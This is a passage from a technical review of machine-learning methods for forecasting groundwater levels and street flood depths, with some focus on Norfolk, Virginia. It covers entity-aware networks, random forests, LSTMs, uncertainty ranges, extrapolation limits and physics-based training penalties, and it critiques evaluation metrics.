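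They tested every version on data from 2012 to 2015, both at wells in the training data and at wells left out of it. For the second test, they divided the wells into ten groups and left one group at a time out of training. The scores below are average NSE values.

| Information about each well | Wells in training | Wells left out |
|---|---|---|
| 18 environmental features | 0.821 | 0.675 |
| 18 random numbers | 0.822 | 0.677 |
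| 9 features of past levels | 0.823 | 0.691 |
| 9 random numbers | 0.814 | 0.682 |
| None | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| Separate network per well | 0.813 | – |

These are the scores as first published. A later *Corrigendum to "On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models"* (Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda, 2025) reported a minor error in the data-processing code.

Random numbers worked as well as real descriptions of the wells. The network apparently used either one as an identifier, which let it memorise how each well behaves without learning how features such as sandy soil affect groundwater. This helps at wells the network was trained on. At one of them, the versions with descriptions or random numbers all scored above 0.8, while the version with neither scored 0.169. At a new well, the identifier is unfamiliar and can only make the forecast worse, so the version with neither did best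 there. It had learned an average response to weather, which suits many wells fairly well.

The problem may be that there are too few wells. The soil map alone has 23 categories, which leaves fewer than five wells per soil type on average, and almost no two wells have the same full description. Heudorfer and colleagues therefore leave open whether a larger dataset would let a network learn from the descriptions. They also suspect that soil and geology maps are too coarse to describe the ground around a single well.

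The average scores also don't show the large differences between training runs. Across ten runs from random starting points, the NSE at a typical left-out well varied by about 0.5 between the best and worst runs, compared with about 0.05 at wells in the training data. If a city trained such a network only once, the quality of its forecasts for an unmeasured district could depend largely on chance.

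The network also cannot, on its own, forecast the depth of groundwater at a place without a well. The researchers rescaled each record by its own average and spread, so the network predicts whether the level is high or low for that well. Converting this into metres below the street requires the average and spread at that spot, which only measurements there can supply. The scores for left-out wells therefore measure how well the network predicts the timing and shape of rises and falls, rather than the actual depth, which matters most for street flooding.

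Doubts about site descriptions extend to other water models. *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* (Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz, 2025) says that adding descriptions improves scores significantly, but cites recent studies suggesting that networks do not use them effectively. The preprint had a blunter title, *Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Have Not Yet Achieved Entity Awareness*.

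Work on shared networks has continued despite these doubts, partly because maintaining one model is much easier than maintaining hundreds. Kunz, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a global spatial machine learning model for seasonal groundwater level predictions*, use a single model to make seasonal forecasts at many German wells. *Advancing short term groundwater level forecasting using temporal fusion transformer* presents two shared models for forecasts up to twelve weeks ahead, but still describes separate models for each well as the state of the art. These models extend shared networks to the longer forecasts that water managers need. Before using one at an unmeasured site, a buyer should ask for its scores at wells left out of training, and for its scores at the same wells when random numbers replace the site descriptions.

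### Fifteen teams predict withheld data

The 2022 Groundwater Time Series Modelling Challenge let each team choose its own model. This avoided a problem with comparisons run by a single group, which may know one model better than the others. *Data-driven modelling of hydraulic-head time series* (Collenteur, Haaf and colleagues, 2024) analyses entries from 15 teams for four wells, in the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the United States. The teams received about 15 years of water levels and had to predict roughly the next five, which the organisers withheld. They had observed weather rather than forecasts for those five years, and the rules barred them from using past levels as an input.

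Eight teams used deep learning and four used other machine learning methods. The remaining three used simple physical models with only 5 to 15 adjustable numbers. Such a model first estimates the recharge $R$, the water that seeps down to the groundwater table, from rain and evaporation. It then adds up the lingering effects of past recharge. In its basic form,

$$h(t) = d + \int_0^\infty \theta(\tau)\, R(t-\tau)\, d\tau,$$

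where $h$ is the groundwater level, $d$ the level it would settle to without recharge, and $\theta(\tau)$ the effect that a unit of recharge still has after a time $\tau$. Fitting the model means finding $d$, the shape of $\theta$ and a few numbers for the soil.

The simple models generally did about as well as the machine learning models. By mean absolute error, deep learning teams took the top two places at the Dutch well, simple models at the German well and other machine learning methods at the Swedish well. The simple models did clearly worse only at the American well, mainly because two of the three teams using them left out the level of a nearby river, which their models could have used. Across all teams, the average NSE was 0.80 on the years they were given and 0.64 on the withheld years.

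The random forest was the main tree-based method in the challenge. Two teams used it alone and a third combined it with other models. They gave it the supplied weather data, plus earlier values and multi-day averages, because a tree does not retain earlier inputs. At least one of the top two teams at the Swedish well used random forests, though even the best models were less accurate there than at the other wells. Among the machine learning teams, only the one that used no trees gave good error ranges.

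A standard random forest also can't predict a groundwater level lower than any in its training data, because it averages past cases. A supplier therefore can't rely on it to estimate how far a well could fall in an unprecedented drought. Collenteur and colleagues report that learned models can predict extremes beyond the observed range, and the Dutch well supports this, since its withheld years were much drier than the earlier ones. But the model that did best there used deep learning rather than a random forest.

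Many teams were also far too confident. Each was supposed to give a range that would contain 95% of the measurements, but depending on the well, the ranges from five to eight teams contained half or fewer. This was partly because the organisers did not at first specify which kind of range they wanted, and some teams submitted a narrower kind. Five teams, using either deep learning or simple models, gave reasonable to very good ranges at every well they modelled, so the method of estimating uncertainty mattered more than the type of model. A pump operator who needs to know the worst plausible level may find a good range more useful than a slightly better average score.

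The organisers chose wells with long, nearly complete records and little apparent human influence. They originally included a fifth well, in Sweden, but dropped it because every model did worse there than a constant prediction of the average. They also excluded two teams whose models performed that badly elsewhere. The reported scores are therefore better than a utility should expect at any given well.

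### Pumping that nobody records

Pumping lowers the groundwater table around a well, and weather data contain no direct record of it. The simple model above can include it as one more term,

$$h(t) = d + \int_0^\infty \theta(\tau)\, R(t-\tau)\, d\tau - \int_0^\infty \phi(\tau)\, Q(t-\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where $Q$ is the pumping rate and $\phi$ describes how pumping lowers the level over time. Suppose the rate stays at $Q_0$ throughout the training years. The last term is then a constant, $\Phi Q_0$, where $\Phi$ is the total effect of one unit of steady pumping. A model that knows only the weather absorbs this constant into $d$ and may fit the record very well. If the rate later changes to $Q_1$, the true level will eventually differ from the forecast by

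$$-\Phi\,(Q_1 - Q_0),$$

whatever the weather does. In an invented case where every 1,000 cubic metres a day lowers the level by 20 cm, an increase from 2,000 to 4,000 leaves the forecast 40 cm too high, week after week.

Pumping that follows the weather is harder to detect. Farmers irrigate and residents water gardens in hot, dry weeks, so a network given temperature data can learn the combined effect of heat and pumping. Its forecasts would then stay accurate until the pumping pattern changed, for example because the city banned garden watering or a new wellfield opened nearby. Collenteur and colleagues warn more generally that an input may improve a model only because it stands in for something else.

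The Upper Rhine results contain a possible example. Wunsch and colleagues found the northern wells harder to forecast and attribute this to heavy groundwater extraction. At a well in Fehlheim, the convolutional network had a root mean square error of 58 cm using only rain and humidity as inputs. Its average bias was 56 cm, so nearly all of the error was a steady offset, as expected after a change in pumping. Pumping probably isn't the whole explanation, because NARX had an error of only 25 cm with the same inputs.

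A good score can also mislead, as at Fehlheim, where NARX had an NSE of 0.86 but its predictions explained only 18% of the variation in the measured level. The NSE that Wunsch and colleagues use compares a model's errors with those from always predicting the average level before 2012. Judging from the scores, the water at Fehlheim later stood about 67 cm from that average. A model can therefore score well by predicting values near the new level, even if it gets most of the rises and falls wrong. Where pumping has shifted a well's level, a utility should look at the errors themselves as well as the NSE.

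Adding measured groundwater levels corrects a forecast for pumping that has already happened, but not for pumping that starts after the forecast is made. At Fehlheim, adding them reduced the convolutional network's typical error over twelve weeks from 50 cm to 9 cm.

Weather data also leave out influences other than pumping. At a well near a large ship lock on the Rhine, none of the three networks scored above 0.06 using weather data alone. At another well close to the river, adding the Rhine's water level markedly improved the NARX forecast. But Wunsch and colleagues note that such data often don't go back far enough or aren't available for the forecast period.

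A water supplier has more reason than most to worry about this, because its own pumping is often the main influence on its wells. The published scores are weak evidence of accuracy at such wells, because Heudorfer and colleagues used wells where weather dominates, and the challenge organisers also avoided wells with obvious human influence. A weather-only forecast describes what will happen if everyone keeps pumping as they did in the training years, so a supplier can't use it to work out how far extra pumping in a drought would lower the level.

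The supplier can fix part of this by including its past pumping rates in the training data, then running the model with the rates it plans for the coming months. It may also need to discard years from before a major wellfield opened, since Wunsch and colleagues caution that a network trained on old data can learn behaviour that no longer applies. The record will still lack pumping from private wells and by neighbouring utilities. The best safeguard against this gap is to keep measuring the groundwater level and to treat several weeks of forecast errors in the same direction as a sign that someone's pumping has changed.

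## Predicting water depth on Norfolk's streets with random forests

Drivers and road crews need to know how deep the water will be on a particular street, which groundwater forecasts don't tell them. Researchers at the University of Virginia trained random forests to predict this, using hourly depths from the TUFLOW simulation at 16,914 road segments in Norfolk. The forests run in seconds, and their average error against the simulation is about 5 cm, but some errors are large. In one test storm, a forest missed about half of the streets that the simulation showed as impassable. Both forests and LSTMs are likely to underestimate the flooding in a storm much larger than any in their training data.

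### How a tree splits and a forest averages

To choose each yes-or-no question in a decision tree, the training program tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split with the smallest remaining squared error:

$$\min_{j,\,s}\left[\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\le s}(y_i-\bar y_{\text{left}})^2+\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}>s}(y_i-\bar y_{\text{right}})^2\right].$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of case $i$, $s$ is the threshold, $y_i$ is the depth in case $i$, and the two $\bar y$ values are the average depths on either side of the split. The following example uses six invented cases.

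| Case | Elevation | Rain in the hour | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 m | 25 mm | 40 cm |
| B | 1.6 m | 30 mm | 34 cm |
| C | 1.2 m | 5 mm | 10 cm |
| D | 1.5 m | 2 mm | 6 cm |
| E | 3.0 m | 28 mm | 8 cm |
| F | 3.5 m | 4 mm | 2 cm |

Predicting the overall average for every case gives a squared error of 1,293. The best split on elevation, at 2.3 m, lowers it to 885, and the best split on rain, at 15 mm, lowers it to 611, so the tree splits on rain first. Among the three cases with heavy rain, a second split, on elevation at 2.3 m, separates A and B from E. If the tree stops there, it predicts 37 cm of water for low streets in heavy rain, 8 cm for high streets in heavy rain, and 6 cm for any street in light rain.

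A single tree tends to fit its training cases too closely, so a forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the cases, and averages their predictions. For a street at 1.4 m in an hour with 35 mm of rain, the tree above predicts 37 cm. A tree whose sample lacked case B would predict 40 cm, and one whose sample lacked case A would predict 34 cm. The three predictions average 37 cm.

### A forest trained on simulated storms

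In *Training machine learning surrogate models from a high-fidelity physics-based model*, Zahura, Goodall and colleagues (2020) built the random forest that later work in Norfolk started from. It predicts the maximum water depth on each 50 m road segment in each hour. McSpadden and colleagues, who reused its data, list eight features. Five describe the weather and tide: rain in the hour, rain in that hour's wettest 15 minutes, rain over the previous 2 and 72 hours, and the tide level. The other three describe the street.

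The first street feature is elevation. The second, the topographic wetness index, is $\ln(a/\tan\beta)$, where $a$ is the area draining through each metre of contour and $\beta$ is the slope. It is high on flat ground below a large slope, where runoff collects. The third, depth to water, is low for ground close to open water and barely above it. It comes from a terrain map and, despite its name, contains no groundwater measurements.

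The researchers trained the forest on thirteen storms and tested it on four others. They trained it once on the city's six most flood-prone street segments and once on all 16,914. The mean absolute error was 3.6 cm for the six segments and 4.7 cm for the whole area, where the root mean square error was 8.4 cm. The forest ran about 3,000 times faster than TUFLOW.

Deep water is rare in the data, so the researchers repeated the cases with at least 30 cm of water until there were as many of them as all other cases. This improved the predictions.

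### Adding tidal floods

Zahura and Goodall (2022), in *Predicting combined tidal and pluvial flood inundation*, compared a forest trained on 16 rainstorms with one trained on the same storms plus 8 high-tide events. Both used 30 trees and seven of the eight features, omitting rainfall in the wettest 15 minutes. The combined forest took 56 minutes to train and about 4 seconds to predict an event.

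The table shows how well each forest identified the streets where TUFLOW simulated at least 30 cm of water, the depth at which a road becomes impassable.

| Test event | Main cause | Recall, rain-only | Precision, rain-only | Recall, combined | Precision, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2017 | Rain | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 6 May 2018 | Rain | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 28 May 2018 | Rain | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
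| 11 August 2018 | Rain | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 8 November 2017 | Tide | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 9 September 2018 | Tide | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Adding tidal events to the training data greatly improved the forecasts of tidal flooding and only slightly changed those of rain flooding. The forest trained only on rain storms already had the tide level as an input, and its training storms included a tide of 1.38 m, higher than any in the tidal set. But its high tides all came on days of heavy rain, so it had few examples of the effect of a high tide alone. A city should therefore check that the training data contain each kind of flood it expects, as well as the right inputs.

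On 6 May 2018, the combined forest had an average error of only 5 cm but missed 52% of the impassable streets. It found 80% of the streets with at least 10 cm of water, so it probably predicted some water on many of the impassable streets it missed. A city could catch some of these streets by closing roads at a lower predicted depth, but this would cause more false alarms.

On one street where rainwater collects, the forest also predicted that water from the same storm would drain much sooner than it did in the simulation. The error was about 22 cm, even though the predicted peak was close. The forest predicts each hour separately, and its only information about earlier hours is the rainfall totals, so it has no direct record of water already standing in the road.

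Rankings of which features matter most can also mislead. The standard ranking for the combined forest put 72-hour rainfall first and the tide last, although the tidal events had clearly improved the forest. When Zahura and Goodall examined individual predictions instead, they found that the tide mattered a great deal on a street that floods from the sea. A city that relied on the overall ranking might wrongly conclude that it could do without its tide gauge.

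### Forests against recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes the hours in order, so it should be better at tracking water as it builds up and drains. McSpadden and colleagues tested an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design that uses one gate both to discard old information and to add new. Each network processes four hours of rain and tide data, combines the result with the three street features, and predicts the depth for one hour. The table compares the networks' errors, in centimetres, with those of the 2020 forest.

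| Model | MAE, six streets | RMSE, six streets | MAE, all streets | RMSE, all streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.6 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| LSTM | 3.3 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| GRU | 3.1 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 8.4 |

The random forest and the networks performed almost equally well across the whole area. On the six flood-prone streets, the networks had a lower average error, but the forest made fewer large errors, which matter more for road closures.

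The comparison is not quite even. The networks are at a disadvantage because their scores leave out the first four hours of each storm, which are usually easy to predict. But McSpadden and colleagues appear to have chosen the network design partly by its error on the four test storms, which would favour the networks.

The networks did just as well without data on rainfall in the wettest 15 minutes of each hour, which is useful in practice because no suitable forecast of it exists. However, the forests and networks all used measured rain and tide for the hour they predicted, as in the main groundwater test by Bowes and colleagues. In real use, errors in the rain forecast would add to those in the table.

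### Models that state their uncertainty

McSpadden and colleagues favour neural networks mainly because several established methods can add an uncertainty range to a network's prediction. A supervisor can act differently on "20 cm, probably between 15 and 25" than on "20 cm, anywhere from 0 to 80". A wide range could also be a sign that the weather or the street is unlike anything in the training data. But a random forest can also provide a range, from the spread of the depths it averages, so this argument supports stating uncertainty more than it supports choosing networks over forests.

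Goldenberg, McSpadden and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Quantified Machine Learning for Street Level Flooding Predictions in Norfolk, Virginia*, added such ranges to the LSTM. They gave it three outputs and trained each with the loss

$$L_\tau(y,\hat y)=\max\big(\tau(y-\hat y),\,(\tau-1)(y-\hat y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the simulated depth, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\tau$ the share of cases that should fall below the prediction. With $\tau=0.841$, predicting 10 cm too little costs about five times as much as predicting 10 cm too much, so the output settles at a depth that only about 16% of cases exceed. The other outputs use 0.5 and 0.159, which gives a middle estimate and a range that should hold about 68% of cases.

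The researchers then trained the network only on streets with middling values of all three features, about an eighth of the total. Its average error in the test storms was 5 cm on such streets and 40 cm over all of Norfolk's streets. The stated uncertainty rose with the error, with a correlation of 0.95, so users could still identify the least reliable predictions. But the ranges became unreliable, because the share of cases inside them typically differed from the stated share by about 20 percentage points.

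This test used unfamiliar streets in familiar kinds of storm, so it is only weak evidence about a record storm on a familiar street. In a later talk, *Examples of Mission-driven Data Science from Jefferson Lab and ACES*, McSpadden (2026) says that Gaussian processes, a statistical method that compares each new case with the training cases, give wider ranges for unfamiliar cases by design. McSpadden adds that with quantile regression, which Goldenberg and colleagues used, developers have to test whether the ranges widen.

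### One model for 40 streets, or one for each group

The Norfolk networks described so far used one model for every street. Jeong's 2026 University of Virginia dissertation, *Advancing Real-time Urban Flood Prediction through the Integration of Hydrodynamic Modeling*, compared this approach with separate LSTMs for groups of similar streets. The study covered 40 flood-prone streets and again used TUFLOW's depths as the target. The grouped models were more accurate than the shared one.

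*Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) warns river modellers against small, uniform datasets. That warning applies less to Norfolk's streets. Removing dissimilar streets loses less information than removing river basins would, because a new basin usually brings new storms, whereas another street in Norfolk mostly adds the same storms again. Groups can still become too small, and if no street in a group has flooded deeply, its model has no examples of deep floods to learn from.

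*Input data and code script for comparing strategies for training LSTM models* (HydroShare, 2026), which contains the study's files, describes two more experiments. One used a group of six streets and varied which streets supplied the previous hour's depths as input to the network. The other added another street to the shared model and to the group it resembled. Recent depths should help with the slow draining that the forest handled badly, but a working system would need a depth sensor on the street or would have to reuse its own earlier predictions, along with their errors.

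Jeong also tested a network that uses terrain-based links to represent how water can pass between streets. It did better than LSTMs without those links. This makes physical sense, since the water on a low street often comes from the streets above it.

### Why both kinds of model can fail in a record storm

A forest can't predict a depth greater than any in its training data, for the same reason that it can't predict a record-low groundwater level. Its prediction is a weighted average of the training depths $y_i$:

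$$\hat y=\sum_i w_i\,y_i\;\le\; y_{\max}\sum_i w_i = y_{\max},\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Repeating or reweighting the deep cases changes the weights $w_i$ but not the maximum. The prediction for a given street usually stops rising well below that limit. In the example above, the forest predicts 37 cm for the low street with 35 mm of rain, and would predict the same depth with 100 mm, because no tree has a rainfall threshold above 30 mm.

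Such a storm is plausible. The heaviest hour in Zahura and Goodall's training storms averaged 35 mm across the gauges. In August 2026, parts of Ghent received up to 155 mm, most of it in two and a half hours. A peak at one place is naturally higher than a citywide average, but a forest could well lack comparable training cases for a storm like that.

An LSTM has a limit for a different reason. Every number $h_j$ in its hidden state lies between −1 and 1, because it is a gate value times a $\tanh$ value. If the prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights $v_j$ and offset $b$, then

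$$\hat y=b+\sum_j v_j h_j \;<\; b+\sum_j |v_j|.$$

With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4 and an offset of 0.1, for instance, the output stays below 1.3 m however much rain falls.

The Norfolk LSTM passes its hidden states through several more layers, so the limit on its predictions is harder to calculate. There is still a limit for any one street, because the rain and tide data reach those layers only as bounded numbers. The uncertainty ranges that Goldenberg and colleagues added are limited in the same way, so they may stop widening just when a storm becomes exceptional. The street features bypass the LSTM and their effect is not bounded in this way, which may help explain why the errors on unfamiliar streets were so large.

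Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, measured this limit in LSTMs that predict river flow in Switzerland, expressed as a depth of water over the whole basin. The weights capped the output at 73 mm a day, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm. In practice the output never passed 60 mm, even with an impossible 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days.

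The bound on the hidden state was only part of the cause. In the one-day storms, the input gate mostly kept the extra rain out of the cell state, or the forget gate discarded earlier information. In the three basins with the strongest response, the LSTM's peak flow rose only 6% when the rain rose 39%. Hydrologists expect a larger share of the rain to run off in a bigger storm, because the ground becomes saturated.

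*HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark that checks water models against basic physical laws, found the same pattern in another river LSTM. When the researchers increased the rain to ten times that of the largest storm, the model predicted that only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain would become runoff.

### Raising the limit

Baste and colleagues tried larger networks and more varied training data. The flows below are in millimetres a day.

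| Network and training data | Limit set by the weights | Highest output in tests | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss rivers | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss rivers | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and US rivers | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Both changes helped, but the highest output remained far below the largest flow in the training data. Giving the largest errors more weight in training raised the limit to about 101 mm, but the highest output did not rise to match, and the model became less accurate overall. A newer LSTM design with different gates lowered the limit to 66 mm.

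A hybrid model did better. It uses an LSTM to set the parameters of a simple water-balance model, which then calculates the flow. Because the water-balance model has to account for all the rain, the hybrid's peak flow rose by 51% in the same three basins where the LSTM's had risen by 6%. The hybrid was slightly less accurate in ordinary conditions, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.79 against 0.84 for the LSTM, but it is probably still the better choice for planning against extreme storms.

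Because a surrogate model's training depths come from a simulation, researchers can also run TUFLOW on invented storms larger than any on record and add the results to the training data. Each run takes up to six hours, so twenty storms would take at most about 120 hours of computing, a modest amount for a city. The added storms raise the maximum depth a forest can predict and give an LSTM examples of larger outputs to learn from, though the Swiss results suggest that a few extreme cases among many ordinary ones may not be enough. The city should also compare the surrogate with TUFLOW on an extreme storm left out of training.

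### From simulated water to real water

The scores for Norfolk's streets compare each model with TUFLOW, but the error that matters to a driver has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\hat y-y_{\text{street}}}_{\text{real error}}=\underbrace{(\hat y-y_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{surrogate's error}}+\underbrace{(y_{\text{sim}}-y_{\text{street}})}_{\text{simulation's error}}.$$

Suppose leaves block a drain that the simulation treats as clear. The simulation gives 10 cm of water, the surrogate predicts 12 cm, and the street has 35 cm. The surrogate's error is 2 cm when scored against the simulation, but its real error is 23 cm. The surrogate's error against the simulation and the simulation's own error sometimes cancel, but a city can't count on that.

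A surrogate's missed floods add to the simulation's in a similar way. If a simulation predicts flooding on 75% of the streets that flood, and a surrogate reproduces 70% of those correct predictions, the surrogate finds about 53% of the flooded streets, plus any it predicts by chance. Image-reading networks that learn whole flood maps from a simulation have the same problem. Random forests trained directly on flood reports avoid it but learn the errors in the reports.

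Zahura and Goodall checked their models against reports of flooding from Waze drivers during the six test events. They counted a report as a match if the model predicted at least 10 cm of water, at any time in the event, on a road visible from the driver's position. TUFLOW matched 87.5% of the reports and the combined forest 90.4%. In the tidal flood of 9 September 2018, TUFLOW matched only 57% and the forest 71%.

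This is encouraging evidence that the models predict water in roughly the right places, but the test is lenient because it doesn't count false alarms. A model that predicted flooding on every street would match every report. That may be why the forest did better than TUFLOW, the simulation it was trained to copy. In several of the test events, about a quarter of the streets where the forest predicted at least 10 cm of water had less than that in TUFLOW, and predicting more wet streets makes a match more likely. Waze reports also give no depth, so they can't show whether the models distinguish a shallow puddle from an impassable road.

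Neither the forests nor the networks cover underpasses. A city that maps these forecasts should mark underpasses as having no forecast, because a driver could easily assume a blank stretch of road is dry.

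## Flood maps with a low average error that miss the flooded streets

The random forests and LSTMs in Norfolk predict one depth for each 50 m of street. Another Norfolk network predicts a whole flood map, pixel by pixel, for the next hour. Most of the map is dry, so a model can have a very low average error and still miss the streets that flood. D'Costa and colleagues compared several versions of the network, and the one with the lowest average error detected only 54.5% of the flooded street pixels. A version trained with penalties for physically implausible water detected 84.9%, but about three in four of the street pixels it marked as flooded were dry.

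### A network that reads terrain as an image

In *A hybrid CNN-LSTM surrogate model for hyper-resolution spatiotemporal flood forecasting*, Wang, Goodall and colleagues (2026) combined a convolutional network with an LSTM. The convolutional network treats terrain data as an image and detects shapes such as hollows and channels, while the LSTM processes rain and tide as time series. Together they produce depth maps on a 2.5 m grid, at 15-minute steps up to an hour ahead.

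The researchers trained the model on TUFLOW simulations. It takes 3.2 minutes per flood event, roughly 75 to 110 times faster than TUFLOW, which takes four to six hours. TUFLOW is therefore too slow for a forecast one hour ahead, but the model can produce a map in time to be used.

D'Costa and colleagues kept this design but changed how they trained it. Each sample is a tile of 128 by 128 pixels with eleven layers of data: elevation, nine recent depth maps, and one layer for the rain and tide readings. The convolutional part is ResNet50, a standard network already trained on photographs. Photographs have three colour layers, so a small adapter first blends the eleven layers into three. A final stage combines the result with the LSTM's output and produces four depth maps, for 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead.

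The nine recent depth maps are a weak point for real use, because in this dataset they come from TUFLOW, and a city has no such maps during a storm. The city could run the simulation to get them, but that would lose the time the network saves. It could instead feed the network's own forecasts back in, but errors could build up. The published tests cover neither option. They also omit the simplest comparison, a forecast that water depths stay as they are in the latest map, which might be hard to beat over 15 minutes.

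### Penalties for implausible water

Ordinary training minimises the squared error, and nothing in that measure stops a network from putting water on a hilltop. D'Costa and colleagues therefore added penalties to it:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{data}}+w_g\,\mathcal L_{\text{gravity}}+w_c\,\mathcal L_{\text{mass}}+\mathcal L_{\text{fa}}.$$

The weight $w_g$ rises from zero to 1, and $w_c$ from zero to 0.1, over the first 15 passes through the data. The maps are close to random early in training, so full penalties would outweigh the fit to the data.

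The gravity penalty applies to water that moves uphill. If $h_k$ is the depth map at step $k$, $\Delta h_k=h_{k+1}-h_k$ the change to the next step, and $s_k$ the height of the water surface (ground plus depth), then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{gravity}}=\frac14\sum_{k=0}^{3}E\big[\max(0,\;\nabla(\Delta h_k)\cdot\nabla s_k)\,(|\Delta h_k|+10^{-6})\big],$$

where $E$ is the average over pixels. Take a surface that rises by 0.02 per pixel to the right. If the forecast adds more water the further right it goes, say 0.01 more per pixel, the product of the two slopes is 0.0002 and the penalty applies. If it adds more water to the left, towards the low end, the product is negative and the penalty is zero.

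In the trained models this penalty is about $10^{-6}$, which D'Costa and colleagues take as confirmation that the models have learned not to predict water flowing uphill. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalty multiplies three small numbers, and three values of 0.01 already give $10^{-6}$. A forecast in which nothing changes would score zero. D'Costa and colleagues also give no figure for the plain model, so it is unclear how much uphill flow there was to remove.

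The mass penalty applies to water that appears from nowhere. It uses $\overline{\Delta h}_k$, the change in depth averaged over a square of five by five pixels:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mass}}=\frac14\sum_{k=0}^{3}\Big(E\big[\max(0,\overline{\Delta h}_k-\epsilon)^2\big]+0.1\,E\big[\max(0,-\overline{\Delta h}_k-\epsilon)^2\big]\Big),\qquad \epsilon=0.01+0.5\,\bar r.$$

The allowance $\epsilon$ grows with the average rainfall $\bar r$. In dry weather, a rise of 0.03 exceeds the allowance by 0.02 and adds 0.0004. A fall of the same size adds only a tenth as much, because water can drain away.

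The formula leaves out the tide, water spilling out of a drain, and runoff from the next block, all of which raise the water in Norfolk. The square is only 12.5 m wide on a 2.5 m grid, while water moving at 10 cm a second travels 90 m in 15 minutes. The formula can therefore penalize a correct forecast. D'Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not enforce an exact mass balance, since the network predicts depths but not flows.

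A network that also predicts flows can keep a proper account. Acosta, Herath and colleagues (2025), in *DUALFloodGNN*, use a graph network, which treats each cell of the map as a node and each border between cells as a link. It predicts the volume $V_i$ in every cell and the flow $Q$ across every border. The penalty is then the amount by which each cell's account fails to balance,

$$\sum_i\big|\Delta V_i-\big((Q_{i,\text{in}}-Q_{i,\text{out}})\,\Delta t+R_i\big)\big|,$$

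where $R_i$ is the rain that falls on the cell and $\Delta t$ the length of the step. A matching penalty covers the whole catchment. Acosta and colleagues report that the model predicts volumes, flows and depths substantially better than earlier graph networks for floods.

D'Costa and colleagues' remaining penalty applies to false alarms, meaning predicted water $\hat y$ on ground that is dry in the simulation:

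$$\mathcal L_{\text{fa}}=20\,E\big[\big(\mathbf 1_{\text{dry}}\,\max(0,\hat y)\,m\big)^2\big],\qquad m=1-0.85\,\text{TWI}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1_{\text{dry}}$ is 1 on dry pixels and 0 elsewhere, and TWI is the topographic wetness index, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each tile. The multiplier $m$ makes the penalty for false alarms smaller in low channels, where a flood is plausible, than on ridges. A false prediction of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.2 on a ridge but 0.0045 in the lowest channel. This reduction of almost 98% is larger than the 85% D'Costa and colleagues state, because the multiplier is squared along with the error. They also tried a uniform version with $m=1$ everywhere.

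### Equal average errors, opposite results on the street

The data cover two storms, of 29 August 2017 and 30 September 2022, with 150 samples from each. In the main test, D'Costa and colleagues shuffled all 300 samples, trained on 240 and scored the models on the other 60. They trained six versions:

- The plain model uses ordinary squared error.
- The physics model adds the gravity and mass penalties, and counts errors on wet pixels ten times.
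- A third version is the same but counts errors on wet pixels a hundred times.
- Two versions add a false-alarm penalty to the physics model, either uniform or based on terrain, along with a term that favours mostly dry maps.
- The last version replaces the physical penalties with general ones that favour smooth maps.

| Model | MAE (m) | Street recall | Street precision | Share of map predicted wet |
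|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.009 | 0.545 | 0.580 | 8.5% |
| Physics | 0.016 | 0.849 | 0.261 | 29.6% |
| Physics, wet pixels × 100 | 0.034 | 0.979 | 0.129 | 69.0% |
| Physics, uniform false-alarm penalty | 0.017 | 0.174 | 0.200 | 7.9% |
| Physics, terrain-based false-alarm penalty | 0.013 | 0.390 | 0.469 | 7.6% |
| Smoothness penalties | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.297 | – |

The physics model and the smoothness model have the same average error, but one finds 85% of the flooded street pixels and the other finds 1%. A city that compared only average errors would have no reason to prefer either, and would choose the plain model instead because its average error is lower.

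D'Costa and colleagues did not use a road map to identify streets. They counted a pixel as street if its rescaled wetness index was at least 0.7, which picks out low, flat ground. Their street pixels can therefore include car parks and old creek beds, and may leave out raised roads. Changing the cut-off to 0.6 or 0.8 changed no score by more than 0.001, so the exact value matters little, but that check can't establish that the pixels are roads.

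The study also defines "flooded" loosely. It counts a pixel as flooded when the depth exceeds 0.01, which it labels both as metres and as normalised units. If the unit is metres, the threshold is 1 cm, and cars can drive through much deeper water. The scores therefore measure how well each model separates wet ground from dry, and a model could score well but still be wrong about which streets are impassable.

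The main split also happened to favor both leading models. Across that split and two other random ones, recall averaged 0.442 for the plain model and 0.770 for the physics model. The plain model's recall ranged from 0.31 to 0.54 while its average error barely changed, so a single test can be very misleading about how many flooded streets a model will find.

### What thirty fewer misses cost

Recall and precision together give the number of false alarms. For every 100 street pixels that really flood, a model with recall $r$ and precision $p$ misses $100(1-r)$ of them and raises

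$$100\,r\left(\frac1p-1\right)$$

false alarms. The plain model misses 45.5 pixels and raises 39.5 false alarms. The physics model misses 15.1 and raises 240.4. Choosing the physics model thus avoids about 30 misses at the price of about 201 extra false alarms, or 6.6 for each miss avoided. It is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 6.6 times as much as a false alarm.

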